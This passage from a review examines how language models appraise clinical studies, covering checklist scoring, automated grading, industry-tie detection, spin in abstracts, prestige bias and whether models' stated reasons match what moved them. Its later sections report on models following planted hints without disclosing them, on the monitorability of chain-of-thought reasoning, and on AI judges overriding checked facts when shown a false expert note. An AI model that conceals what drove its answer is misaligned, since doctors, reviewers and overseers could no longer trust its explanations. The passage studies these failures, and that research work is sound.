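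Newer models also differ in how strict they are. In *Variability among large language models in assessing CONSORT compliance*, Tsybulnik, Gillette and Heston (2026) had three models check 20 trial reports against CONSORT, a checklist of what such reports should contain. The average score was 81% from ChatGPT-4o, 64% from Gemini 2.5 Flash and 55% from Claude Sonnet 4.6. If a journal required 90%, five reports would pass with ChatGPT-4o and none with the other two.

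The models agreed almost perfectly on whether a report stated its background and aims. They disagreed most on items such as why the trial stopped and whether the treatments looked alike to patients. Some of that disagreement may be an artefact, because items that didn't apply to a trial were supposed to score zero and a lenient model may have given credit for them. Tsybulnik and colleagues had no human ratings of the 20 trials, so we can't tell which model was right. They cite a study in which two trained people reached kappas of only 0.53 and 0.54 on items that required judgement.

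### Grading thousands of papers

Some researchers have already built systems that appraise studies in bulk. Vowels and Cummins (2026) describe one called *Kurate*, which collects a paper together with its registration, protocol and funding records. Language models extract the relevant facts and link each one to a passage. Kurate then scores the paper on eight dimensions: statistical power, whether the design supports a causal conclusion, preregistration, selective reporting, validity of the measurements, advance planning of the analysis, transparency, and conflicts of interest and funding. It combines the scores into a grade from A to F and separately classifies the paper as fit or unfit to use as evidence.

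Vowels and Cummins applied Kurate to 4,347 papers, of which 3,913 reported randomised trials. It gave 28% of them an A or a B and excluded 53% from use as evidence, including 72 of the 280 papers with an A. A serious problem can rule out a paper whatever its grade. Of the papers published before 2000, 4% got a C or better, compared with 71% of those from 2020 onwards. Research may have improved, but Vowels and Cummins note that older trials also have fewer registrations and protocols to find.

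Kurate was checked against human experts only on extracting facts. On 30 protocols and 30 reports of results not used in development, it matched the experts on 91% of protocol items and 79% of results items. The AC1 values were 0.94 and 0.81, compared with 0.89 for an individual expert, although the expert's figure covers many more questions and so isn't strictly comparable. Kurate was weaker on confidence intervals, which it extracted correctly 63% of the time. It identified the funder in 17 of 28 protocols and 22 of 27 reports.

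Vowels and Cummins acknowledge that nobody has validated Kurate's scores, grades or decisions to exclude papers. The most common problem Kurate found in the excluded papers was selective reporting, in 59% of them. To find it, Kurate has to compare a trial's registration with its published report and decide whether any discrepancy matters, and the test of extraction did not cover that comparison. The exclusion rate is therefore better evidence of Kurate's strictness than of flaws in the literature.

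Its funding score also needs careful reading. Vowels and Cummins give the example of SPRINT, a large, publicly funded trial of blood pressure targets that received an A. SPRINT scored 0.75 out of 1 on conflicts of interest and funding because, according to Kurate, the paper clearly stated its public funding but referred readers to separate forms for the authors' individual interests. The deduction was for how the authors disclosed their interests and doesn't show whether those interests affected the trial.

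### Finding industry ties

DeBono, Amar and colleagues (2025) distinguish more clearly between disclosure and influence in *A large language model-based tool for identifying relationships to industry in research*. They applied their tool, InfluenceMapper, to 2,046 studies that the International Agency for Research on Cancer had considered in its reviews of benzene, cobalt and the sweetener aspartame. InfluenceMapper uses a small OpenAI model with extra training on 7,861 annotated papers. It reads the acknowledgements and declarations, lists every organisation named there, and classifies how each one is connected to the study or to a particular author.

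Two of the researchers then checked every industry tie InfluenceMapper reported. When it reported that a company or trade association had funded a study, it was right 98% to 100% of the time, depending on the substance. It did much worse on research grants to individual authors, where 83% of the reported ties were real for benzene, 59% for cobalt and 54% for aspartame. DeBono and colleagues did not test how many disclosed ties the tool missed, so a report of no ties can't establish that a study is independent.

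A tool that reads declarations cannot find ties that the authors left out. In 52 studies, at least one author had an industry affiliation but disclosed no personal ties to any outside organisation. There may have been more such studies, because the software that prepared the articles failed to extract the employers of about half the authors.

People still had to decide which organisations belonged to industry. DeBono and colleagues found that language models were poor at telling industry bodies with academic-sounding names, such as "Benzene Health Research Consortium", from universities and government institutes. The researchers looked up unfamiliar names online but could not classify many organisations. They found that industry had funded between 4% and 8% of the studies of each substance.

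Deciding what a tie implies takes a different kind of judgement. A company that supplied a laboratory's chemicals may have had no interest in the result, while a trade association that paid for a study of its members' product plainly did. DeBono and colleagues treated ties to trade associations, producers, users and consulting firms as possible sources of bias, but they made that decision themselves and did not examine the studies' methods or conclusions. This division of labour also fits the results of Adam and colleagues, whose models did better on conflicts of interest than on any other domain. A declaration is usually a short, explicit statement near the end of an article, so a model can find it without working out whether the sponsor changed the result.

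## Do spin, funding and prestige sway a model's conclusions?

A model can correctly report that an abstract exaggerates, or that a company paid for a trial, and still fail to allow for this when it judges the treatment. Researchers have tested this most directly for spin, because they can rewrite an abstract in more sober language and compare how a model judges the two versions.

### Spin in trial abstracts

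In *Caught in the Web of Words* (2025), Yun, Zhang and colleagues tested 22 models on 30 pairs of abstracts that Boutron and colleagues had prepared for a 2014 study of human readers. Each pair describes a cancer trial that found no significant difference on any primary outcome. One abstract plays up the treatment, and the other is a neutral rewrite of about the same length. Labels such as "treatment A" replace the drug names, which makes it harder for a reader to rely on a drug's reputation.

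One of the trials compared two drugs in 400 women with advanced breast cancer. The main outcome was how long the cancer took to progress, with a median of 5.4 months on treatment A and 3.4 months on the other drug. The hazard ratio, which compares the rates of progression in the two groups, was 0.92, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.74 to 1.14. The spun abstract concludes that treatment A was at least as effective as the other drug, with results slightly in its favour, and that it offers patients another option. The neutral version gives the same figures for progression but concludes that treatment A was not more effective. It also reports that about a third of the patients in each group had died.

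Yun and colleagues first asked the models whether each abstract contained spin. The models averaged 67% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing, and extra medical training didn't help. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, at 97%, while some models gave the same answer for every abstract.

In a separate prompt, the models rated from 0 to 10 how likely the treatment was to benefit patients. On average, they rated it 3.38 points higher after reading the spun version, compared with 0.71 points for the human experts in the 2014 study. Every model had a larger gap than the experts, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at 2.50 points. Sonnet could identify almost all the spin when asked, so its higher ratings can't be explained by a failure to recognise spin.

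The spun and neutral versions report different results as well as using a different tone, so some gap in the ratings is reasonable. Another trial tested an addition to colposcopy, an examination of the cervix. Its spun abstract highlights women with mildly abnormal test results, among whom the addition raised the detection rate from 11.4% to 14.4%. The neutral version gives the rates for all the women, 19.9% and 21.8%, which were not significantly different. GPT-4o Mini rated the benefit at 7 after the spun version and 3 after the neutral one, but the spun version also reported a larger difference in detection rates.

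The experts' ratings moved much less in response to the same differences, so the models seem to have been more susceptible. But this doesn't show that they were five times as susceptible, because models and people may use a ten-point scale differently. A model that spreads its ratings widely will show a bigger gap than an expert who holds a similar opinion but rates cautiously.

The spin also remained when the models rewrote the abstracts for a ten-year-old reader. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated the treatments 2.47 points higher after reading simplified versions of the spun abstracts, almost the same gap as for the originals. Patients who read only a model's summary could not tell that the optimism came from the trial's authors.

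### Prompts that reduce the effect

Yun and colleagues tried three changes to the prompt. They told the models whether the abstract contained spin, gave them their own earlier answers to that question, or asked them to check for spin and rate the treatment in a single answer. The table shows how much higher the models rated the treatment after reading the spun version.

| Model | Original prompt | Correct label | Model's own label | Check and rate together |
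|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 22 models | 3.38 | 1.94 | 2.59 | 1.14 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.50 | 1.27 | 1.63 | 0.87 |
| GPT-4o | 3.13 | 1.27 | 1.93 | 0.90 |
| Med42 70B (medical) | 4.83 | 3.70 | 4.50 | 3.60 |

Checking and rating together worked best and brought several models close to the experts' 0.71. All three prompts also included an instruction to be more sceptical of abstracts that contained spin, so the models didn't have to work that out themselves.

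The combined prompt also helped models that were poor at detecting spin. They can't have been discounting only the abstracts they correctly identified as spun, so the prompt probably made them more sceptical in general. Lower ratings overall would leave less room for a gap between spun and honest abstracts. GPT-4o Mini's ratings for the colposcopy trial fell from 7 and 3 to 4 and 2, so it rated the honest abstract lower too.

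Yun and colleagues repeated the experiment on 150 abstracts from orthopaedics, emergency medicine and obesity research, using GPT-4o to write the neutral versions. The average gap was smaller, at 1.99 points, perhaps because GPT-4o left some of the spin in. Correct labels reduced the gap to 1.05, but the models' own labels made no difference. All 22 models date from 2024 or earlier, so these figures are a poor guide to how much spin would sway a current model.

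### The question affects how much spin matters

A model that has to answer a factual question may be harder to mislead. In *Large Language Models for Supporting Clear Writing and Detecting Spin*, Koechli, Dennstädt and colleagues (2026) asked three OpenAI models whether 250 cancer trials had met their primary endpoint. Windisch was on the team, and the trials appear to be the ones in the reversed-abstract experiment described earlier. The scores of the best model, o1, imply that it mistook 12 of the 104 failed trials for successes when it read only the abstract's conclusions, and three when it read the whole abstract.

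So o1 rarely followed an optimistic conclusion over the results when given both. These trials weren't selected for spin, which makes the test easier than the one by Yun and colleagues. The questions also differ. Whether a trial met its endpoint has a definite answer, but a judgment about whether a treatment would benefit patients can be influenced by secondary outcomes, subgroups and the authors' enthusiasm. A systematic review needs answers to both kinds of question.

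Koechli and colleagues used o1's mistakes to look for spin. The model mistook ten failed trials for successes when it read only their conclusions, but not when it read the full abstracts. Six of the conclusions didn't mention the primary endpoint. A seventh reported an improvement in a subgroup, and an eighth mixed the primary endpoint with secondary ones without distinguishing them. The other two named the better treatment without making clear that it was the control, which is unhelpful but hardly spin.

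This could be a useful warning system for journal editors, but it detects only spin that misleads the model. If a conclusion omits the primary endpoint, a more skeptical model might infer that the trial failed and therefore flag nothing.

### Statistics that only look rigorous

Impressive statistics can also make a weak claim persuasive. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (Pradhan and Goley, 2026) tested whether they sway newer models, using workplace conversations instead of medical studies. Six models read a chat in which four sources gave conflicting estimates, then gave their own estimate. One source, an analyst, described a sensible method and gave either no statistics, valid statistics or impossible ones, depending on the version of the chat.

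In a chat about customer retention, for example, the analyst estimated from 2,400 accounts that 75% of customers stayed. The valid confidence interval was 72% to 78%, and the impossible one was 74.97% to 75.03%, which would have required data on millions of accounts. In a chat about the spread of a disease, the impossible figure was a correlation of 0.97 between two measurements too noisy to agree that closely.

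The table shows how often three of the models identified the flaw when they reviewed the analyst's claim alone. It also shows the analyst's share of the four sources' total influence on the final estimate, where 25% would mean equal weighting.

| Topic and model | Identified the flaw alone | Influence with no statistics | With valid statistics | With impossible statistics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retention, Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 60% | 72% | 60% |
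| Retention, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 44% | 66% | 44% |
| Retention, GPT-5.4 | 100% | 45% | 62% | 46% |
| Disease, Claude Opus 4.5 | 96% | 74% | 75% | 84% |
| Disease, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97% | 76% | 84% | 88% |
| Disease, GPT-5.4 | 20% | 61% | 69% | 76% |

Pradhan and Goley conclude that models can detect fabricated statistics but don't use this ability when they combine sources. The disease results for the two Claude models support this conclusion. Both models nearly always identified the impossible correlation when given it alone, but in the chat the analyst influenced them more with that correlation than with the valid one.

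The retention results are more encouraging. All three models gave the analyst about as much influence with the impossible interval as with no statistics, so they seem to have ignored the interval. Pradhan and Goley say that a rational reader should find impossible statistics no more credible than none. A human reviewer might go further and distrust the analyst altogether. However, the study's three smaller or open models gave the analyst more weight for the impossible interval than for no statistics.

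Telling models to check the statistics had mixed results. Pradhan and Goley measured reliance on the analyst from 0 (following the other sources) to 1 (adopting the analyst's figure). When they told Opus 4.5 to check whether each source's statistics were consistent, its reliance on impossible figures fell by 0.24 and its reliance on valid ones by only 0.05. Sonnet 4.5's reliance fell by about the same amount for both, so the prompt made it trust the analyst less but did not help it tell impossible figures from valid ones.

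### Do models discount interested sources?

Industry-funded trials reach favourable conclusions more often than other trials, so a careful reader gives some weight to who paid. To test whether a model does the same, an experimenter could change only the funder named in a trial report and see whether the model's verdict changes. Searches of PubMed and arXiv found no such experiment. The tools described earlier only extract the sponsor's name.

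Pradhan and Goley's experiment came close, since it also varied whether sources disclosed a conflict of interest. But the main results average over those disclosures, which would be hard to compare with a funding statement. In one, the analyst mentions bringing in the deal under discussion, which is a personal stake. In another, the analyst says the same method revealed problems with the company a year earlier, which a reader could take as a reason to trust the method.

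*Under the Influence* (Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2026) studied *vigilance*, the ability to decide whose information to use. It gave six recent models 24 tasks, such as choosing the best of four online listings without falling for a scam. A second AI system, which had the right answer, offered suggestions. Its hidden goal was to help the model in some runs and to mislead it in others.

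Without advice, each model succeeded on roughly 70% of the tasks. Malicious advice reduced success by an average of 41 percentage points, and helpful advice raised it by 20. Claude Opus 4.8 lost 75 points on finding a safe download, though there were only four such tasks, and 10 points on choosing a software fix. Models that did well without advice were not reliably better at resisting bad advice.

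Robinson and colleagues then asked the models to estimate the value of each suggested action before taking it. On average, every model gave helpful suggestions a positive value and harmful ones a negative value. As with spin, the models could recognise the problem when asked. A program that used these estimates to decide when to follow the advisor restored much of the lost performance.

In these tasks the advisor's motive was hidden. Robinson and colleagues also describe an earlier study by Wu and colleagues (2025) of how sensitive models are to other people's incentives. It found that models could be appropriately vigilant in controlled settings, but were less so with more realistic material such as online advertising.

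A funding statement poses a different problem from an advisor or an advertisement. The sponsor is usually declared, so the model doesn't have to infer that an interest exists. The malicious advisor always wanted the model to fail, whereas a drug company may well be testing a drug that works. A trial report also describes methods and results that a reader can examine, while an advertisement often gives only the seller's claim. But being wary of published trials doesn't correct for the ones a sponsor withheld. A model could therefore resist scams very well and still dismiss sound industry trials, or accept a one-sided set of them.

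### How much should a sponsor's name matter?

*CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, the guidance for the reporting checklist mentioned earlier, treats a conflict of interest as a risk of undue influence rather than a sign of wrongdoing. That suggests partly discounting the study's evidence, which can be expressed with Bayes factors. Igoe and colleagues suggest that their method of measuring changes in a model's belief could be used to study conflicts of interest and institutional affiliations.

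In an invented example, a reader initially thinks a drug has a 50% chance of working. If it works, 90% of published independent trials favour it, and if it doesn't, 30% still do. For trials the manufacturer paid for, the figures are 95% and 50%, because the company tends to publish its successes.

| Published result | Funding | Bayes factor | Belief that the drug works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable | Independent | 0.90/0.30 = 3 | 75% |
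| Favourable | Manufacturer | 0.95/0.50 = 1.9 | 66% |
| Unfavourable | Independent | 0.10/0.70 = 0.14 | 12.5% |
| Unfavourable | Manufacturer | 0.05/0.50 = 0.10 | 9% |

A manufacturer's favourable trial of its own drug is still evidence for the drug, but weaker evidence than a favourable independent trial. Its unfavourable trial counts slightly more than an independent one, because the company had reason to avoid publishing it. The Merck trial that found more heart attacks with rofecoxib is an example.

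An experiment that changes only the stated funder should therefore include results unfavourable to the sponsor. A model that discounts every industry trial by the same amount would look suitably careful if all the trials favoured the sponsor, but it would also play down a company's evidence against its own drug. The exact size of the discount depends on the invented percentages, and real percentages vary by field and period.

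### Prestigious papers and named authors

Researchers have tested the effect of prestige with the kind of experiment that is missing for funding. In *Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation*, Jinadu, Ghazvinian and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to choose the best of ten computer science papers for each of 250 research questions. The models saw each paper's title, abstract, authors, affiliations, venue (the journal or conference) and citation count. They also saw each author's h-index, which is 50 if 50 of the author's papers have at least 50 citations each.

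Jinadu and colleagues then swapped these details between high-prestige and low-prestige papers, leaving the titles and abstracts unchanged. The models changed their choice 39% of the time. Some of those changes may be chance, because the models ran at their default settings, which can produce different answers to the same prompt. But chance alone shouldn't systematically favour one group of papers, and the models' choices did shift between groups.

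| Paper's original standing | Share of the candidates | Share chosen with real details | Share chosen after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 30% | 52.1% | 32.5% |
| Middle | 30% | 20.8% | 29.0% |
| Low | 20% | 11.8% | 20.2% |
| Emerging (recent) | 20% | 15.3% | 18.3% |

The top papers lost most of their advantage without their prestigious details, even though their abstracts were the same. This is good evidence that the details mattered. The effect varied a lot by model. GPT-5.4 changed its choice 22% of the time, while Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller and older model, did so 63% of the time. None of the three leading commercial models reasoned at length before answering, so the results may not apply to models that do.

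A second manipulation gave middling papers an elite venue, famous authors and three to five times as many citations, but it had less effect than the first. Overall, the models chose these papers only 1.06 times as often as expected by chance, and GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose them slightly less often than chance. A strong instruction to judge only the abstract reduced the changes after a swap from 44% to 31% but hardly affected the changes after papers gained prestige.

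Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar (2026), in *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias*, found that a venue's prestige had no consistent effect. They gave seven models true and false claims with real or invented citations, and varied the venue across four levels of prestige. Error rates differed by less than four percentage points, in no regular order, so an invented article in *Nature* had about the same effect as one in an obscure journal. This finding may be compatible with that of Jinadu and colleagues, since prestige may matter more when a model has to choose between sources. Khurana and colleagues had models judge one claim at a time, while Jinadu and colleagues had models compare ten papers side by side, with citation counts and h-indices shown.

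Attaching an invented citation to a true claim raised the models' error rates by 3 to 22 percentage points. Khurana and colleagues describe this as a failure under pressure from authority, but a model that deferred to citations should have accepted true claims more readily. For Llama 3.1 8B, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 mini, invented citations also reduced errors on false claims. The likelier explanation for these three is that citations made them more suspicious of the claims attached to them.

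An author's nationality can affect a model's judgement too. The University of Zurich's *AI Evaluates Texts Without Bias* describes an experiment by its researchers Germani and Spitale, published in *Science Advances* in 2025. Four models wrote short statements on 24 controversial topics, such as vaccine mandates, and then rated how far they agreed with the statements. When the prompt named no author, the models' ratings agreed with each other more than 90% of the time. When it attributed the same text to a person from China, all four agreed with it less, including the Chinese model DeepSeek. Most models also gave slightly lower ratings to text attributed to another AI.

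These were opinion pieces, so the result doesn't establish how a model would treat a Chinese clinical trial. But the influence was clearly illegitimate, since the model had the whole argument and the author's nationality didn't affect its quality. UZH suggests running an evaluation twice, with and without the source named.

### When is prestige evidence?

Jinadu and colleagues count any change of choice as bias, because the user asked for the paper that best addressed a question and the model used reputation without disclosing it. They add that it would not be bias if the user had asked for highly cited work. Systematic reviewers are a little more permissive. Sterne and colleagues would give an experienced trials unit the benefit of the doubt about its random sequence, because the unit's experience is evidence about something the article omits.

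A reader who has only an abstract can reasonably give some weight to a journal's prestige, because the abstract leaves out most of the methods and a demanding journal may have checked some of them. If the full article describes the randomisation and blinding, the journal's name should add little to the reader's judgement of them. Jinadu and colleagues think that giving models the full text might reduce the influence of prestige, but they tested only titles and abstracts.

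Citation counts are weaker evidence than a unit's record of running trials, because they measure attention and grow with age. Suppose the four small pain trials came out 20 years ago and together have 900 citations, while the large trial appeared last month and has none. That gap reflects the trials' ages and doesn't show which result is right. Some of the 900 citing papers may also have copied the reference from one another, so a model that relied on the total would be counting votes again. If many researchers then used that model to find papers, the small trials would collect still more citations.

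## Are the reasons a model gives the ones that moved its answer?

In the experiment by Jinadu and colleagues, models chose papers partly for their authors' reputations without disclosing it. A model could appraise medical studies just as misleadingly, even if every sentence it wrote was true. In the pain example, a model that has read mostly favourable accounts of the treatment could settle on "it works", then criticise the large trial because half its patients never turned up and ignore the lack of blinding in the small ones. A model that had settled on "it doesn't work" could do the reverse, and either appraisal would look careful to someone who read only that one.

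Models' criticisms seem to depend on more than a paper's flaws. In *Style over Substance?* (2026), researchers changed how confidently papers were worded but kept the science the same, then had models review them. The models preferred the confident versions, often by enough to change whether they would accept a paper. The points they raised and how favourably they discussed them also varied with the wording.

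Models do not always follow the sources they call credible, so asking a model what influenced it is not enough. A tester has to change something in the input and see whether the answer changes.

### Changing one feature

The standard test of faithfulness has three steps.

1. The tester gives the model some studies and records its verdict.
2. The tester changes one feature, such as the funding line, and runs the model again.
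3. If the verdict changes, the tester checks whether the new explanation mentions that feature.

The result is a *disclosure rate*:

disclosure rate = changed verdicts whose explanations mention the feature / all changed verdicts

In an invented example, a tester has 100 sets of studies and changes the funder in each from a public body to the manufacturer. The model's verdict changes in 30 sets, and funding appears in nine of those 30 explanations. The other 21 leave out the only thing that changed. The disclosure rate is 9/30, or 30%, because the 70 sets with unchanged verdicts aren't counted. With only 30 cases, this estimate is rough, and its 95% interval runs from about 17% to 48%.

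Some of the 30 changes may be due to chance. If the tester runs the unedited sets twice and 10 verdicts change between runs, funding probably accounts for only about 20 of the 30 changes. If all nine explanations that mention funding are among those 20, the disclosure rate is 45%.

A model can also cite a reason that didn't affect its answer. Suppose it criticises the manufacturer's funding in all 100 explanations, but changing the funder never alters a verdict. Readers would wrongly think that the model had discounted the sponsored trials. The disclosure rate can't reveal this, because it is zero divided by zero when no verdicts change. The tester has to count how often removing a stated reason changes the answer.

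In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) had six models answer 150 medical exam questions and list the clinical concepts behind their answers. The researchers then removed one concept at a time from the question and asked again, and the answer changed only 23.3% of the time. In one question, a newborn had a cleft palate, a small jaw and a heart defect, and GPT-4o mini diagnosed a genetic syndrome. It kept that answer when the researchers removed the facial features but changed it when they removed the heart defect.

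That doesn't prove the model ignored the facial features. A doctor might also keep a diagnosis if one of several signs pointing to it were removed. Similarly, if all the trials of a drug are tiny, "uncertain" may be the right verdict whoever paid for them. Testers can partly avoid this problem by asking for a probability, which can change even when the verdict stays the same.

Bolla and colleagues also found that removing a concept changed wrong answers more often (39.8%) than right ones (21.2%), and changed answers more often on hard questions. They suggest that models take shortcuts on easy questions and rationalise afterwards. A simpler explanation is that a model unsure of its answer will change it after almost any edit.

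### What models disclose about planted hints

Most research on disclosure uses multiple-choice questions with a planted hint, which are much easier to score than reviews of evidence. The explanation being tested is usually the model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes before its answer. Turpin and colleagues introduced the method in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), they biased the prompts, for example by attributing an answer to an authority. The models' answers shifted, but their reasoning didn't mention the bias.

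In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues repeated the test on models trained to reason at length. They planted six kinds of hint in questions from MMLU (57 academic subjects) and GPQA (graduate-level science). According to Young, when a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Explanations that omitted the hint tended to be longer than those that disclosed it, so a long explanation is not evidence of candour. When reinforcement learning made models exploit hints more, they disclosed doing so less than 2% of the time.

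Young then tested the same six types of hint on 12 open models. Every hint pointed to a wrong answer. The table covers the five types that consisted of added text. Together, these five types changed 10,276 answers.

| What the hint claimed | Answers it changed | Disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| The model had chosen this answer before | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor favoured this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
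| The question's metadata gave this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expected this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Someone had broken into the answer key | 3,232 | 79.4% |

The overall disclosure rate was 69.7%, and individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, about twice its rate in the earlier study. Young suggests that the newer hints were more explicit, the scoring was more generous, and the model may have been updated. A disclosure rate therefore depends on the test as well as the model.

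The rate also depends on what counts as disclosure. Young's main score came from Claude Sonnet 4, which judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. A second method counted certain key phrases as disclosure and sent only the remaining cases to a panel of models. For the professor hint, the rate was 53.9% with the first method and 97.3% with the second. The same problem would arise with funding, since an explanation can name a trial's sponsor without citing the sponsor as an influence on the verdict.

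Most readers see only a model's final answer. In a rough keyword count, Young found that about 87.5% of the chains of thought acknowledged the hint, compared with 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young describes this as suppression, but an answer to a multiple-choice question may leave out the hint just because it is short. Either way, a doctor who read only the answer would usually not learn about the hint's influence.

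The experiment closest to editing a funding line is in *The Silent Judge*, by Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025). They asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash to choose the better of two texts, and swapped labels that gave each text's source or date. On everyday factual questions, GPT-4o chose the first answer 72% of the time when it was labelled 2025 and the other 1950, but 42% of the time when the dates were swapped. Neither model mentioned a label in any explanation. An answer from 1950 may well be out of date, so the date could have been a good reason for the choice, but the models still didn't give it. The models also had to choose before explaining, so the explanation could not have affected the choice.

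In a systematic review, the funding line would be inside an article the model had retrieved, and models may be less likely to disclose the influence of information that reaches them this way. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 open models with clues to a user's preferences, such as political views. The same text appeared either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call. When answers followed the preference, every model was less likely to acknowledge tailoring them if the clue came from the tool. The gap ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1 32B. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning didn't reliably close the gap. A sponsor's name is a different kind of clue, but these results suggest that tests with hints in the question may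 overstate how readily models would disclose the influence of details in articles.

### Does leaving something out make an explanation unfaithful?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that an explanation can be incomplete without being false, since no short text can describe everything that happens inside a model. They ran other tests on explanations that had failed the hint test, such as replacing the written reasoning with three dots to see whether the answer changed. For some models, more than half of the explanations passed one of the other tests, so the reasoning did affect the answer even though it didn't mention the hint.

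Zaman and Srivastava also had models write many explanations for the same question. When the hint came from a professor, Gemma 3 4B mentioned it in at least one of 16 explanations nearly 90% of the time. They take this as a sign that many omissions come from compression. But a model that mentioned the hint in only 13% of its explanations would also reach about 90% over 16 independent attempts, and a reader normally sees only one explanation. More attempts hardly helped when the hint was in the metadata.

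Their objection is a good reason not to call every omission deceptive. It is weaker when the omitted factor is a sponsor's name or a journal's prestige, because a reader might reject the verdict on learning that such a factor had decided it. An appraisal that omits the deciding factor fails as an explanation even if everything else in it is accurate.

### Is stated reasoning more reliable on hard tasks?

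There is some evidence that the reasons a model gives are the ones that moved its answer. Emmons and colleagues argued in 2025 that a model has to write out any calculation it can't do internally, which lets a reader see it. Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, tested this idea on 11 models by adding hints to questions that each model could usually answer correctly without help. Simple hints stated an answer outright, while complex hints required the model to work the answer out, for example by doing arithmetic.

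All 11 models followed simple hints more often than chance would explain, and much of the time they did not disclose this. GPT-5.5 gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint 38 percentage points more often than it chose that answer when there was no hint. With complex hints, this gap fell to 5 points for GPT-5.5 and close to zero for most models. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed complex hints often, but it nearly always disclosed them.

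Dhoot and colleagues couldn't tell whether the fall occurred because models were unable to solve the hint silently or because they were less willing to follow it once they had to reason about it. In a further experiment with five kinds of puzzle, models tended to write out their working even when they could have solved the puzzle without it. That is encouraging, but Dhoot and colleagues warn that training could remove this habit because models don't need it.

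In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained *probes*, small programs that read information from a model's internal activity, to predict the final answers of DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b while the models were still reasoning. Another model tried to identify the answer from only the text so far. On MMLU questions, which mostly require recall, the probes could often predict the answer almost from the start, long before it appeared in the text. On the harder GPQA questions, the probes and the model reading the text improved at almost the same rate for DeepSeek-R1, though the rates were less similar for gpt-oss-120b.

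A model can have an answer early and still be honest. A doctor may recognise a rash at once and then correctly explain how to identify it. But *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) reports that an early answer can produce bad reasoning. When researchers altered models' internal activity to push them towards a wrong answer, the models sometimes invented facts to support it or drew conclusions that didn't follow from what they had written.

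Answering a familiar medical question may be more like recall, while weighing unfamiliar, conflicting trials may be more like solving a hard problem. A model may have to write out its steps to pool five trials, but it can still favour a sponsor, a famous journal or an abstract's last sentence without calculating anything. Models often follow simple hints like these without saying so.

### Sound reasoning with the wrong verdict

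Disclosure also doesn't ensure that the conclusion follows the evidence. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) studied AI judges that check whether another AI has completed a task and have tools to inspect the work themselves. When the researchers added a false note saying that an expert had already reviewed the work and reached the opposite verdict, the judges reversed up to 40% of their correct verdicts, depending on the judge and the task.

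In one case, a judge confirmed that all 200 rows of a database had moved to their new location, then deferred to the note and marked the work as failed. In 67% and 75% of the two Claude judges' harmful reversals, the judge investigated, stated the correct conclusion and then overrode it. Both judges were also more likely to reverse a verdict after investigating longer. An expert's opinion is some evidence, and the judges had no proof that the note was false, but they had checked the facts directly. Simple countermeasures reduced harmful reversals but didn't eliminate them, and also made the judges ignore some notes that would have corrected their mistakes.

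*Cherry-pick Override* (2026) describes a similar failure with conflicting evidence. Two models sometimes gave a one-sided verdict on a claim, even though "conflicting" was an available answer. When asked separately about the same evidence, they could quote one passage that supported the claim and another that refuted it. They could recognize the conflict but didn't use that ability in their verdicts, much as models in the study by Yun and colleagues could often detect spin but not resist it.

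### Has anyone tested this on evidence synthesis?

Apparently nobody has published the full test, in which researchers change one feature of a set of conflicting medical studies, compare the model's verdicts, and check whether its explanations mention that feature. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) found at least one direct test of faithfulness in clinical reasoning, but no clinical study that compared a model's internal state with its stated reasoning. It recommends extending tests that alter the input beyond multiple-choice questions to written lists of possible diagnoses.

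Existing experiments on trial reports include parts of the test. Windisch reversed the results of cancer trials, but the models answered in one word, so they gave no explanations to check. *Faithfulness vs. Safety* (Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues, 2026) replaced the treatments in real trial evidence with made-up words, toxic substances and other implausible options. The models overwhelmingly accepted the altered evidence and answered confidently, without caveats. The "faithfulness" in the title means following the supplied evidence, which a model can do while giving a false account of its reasons.

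### Comparing internal readings with stated ratings

Another approach is to compare what a model reports with what a probe detects inside it. Wu and Shi (2026) did this for judgements of people's motives in *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*. They had Gemma 4 12B read about a physician who reported a colleague for billing an insurer for services never provided, then rate statements about why the physician did so.

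Wu and Shi trained a probe for each of four motives, using texts about 70 everyday events. Each event had four versions that differed only in the stated reason for the person's action. They then took two measurements just before the model gave its rating. The internal reading came from the probe, and the stated rating came from the probabilities the model assigned to the numbers 1 to 6. They put both on a scale where 1 matches texts that state the motive and 0 matches texts that state an opposing one. The table gives the results when the physician reported the fraud to the clinic's compliance office.

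| Motive | Internal reading | Stated rating |
|---|---|---|
| Duty | 0.69 | 1.18 |
| Concern for others | 0.05 | 0.79 |
| Self-interest | −0.11 | −0.15 |
| Intent to harm | 0.10 | −0.02 |

The stated ratings of duty and concern for others were clearly higher than the internal readings. For self-interest and intent to harm, the differences were within the margin of error. The model rated these two motives lower than human participants did, but the probes showed no sign that it was hiding a more cynical judgment. When the physician's wish to harm the colleague was explicit in the story, both the stated rating and the internal reading rose, so the probe could detect that motive when it was present.

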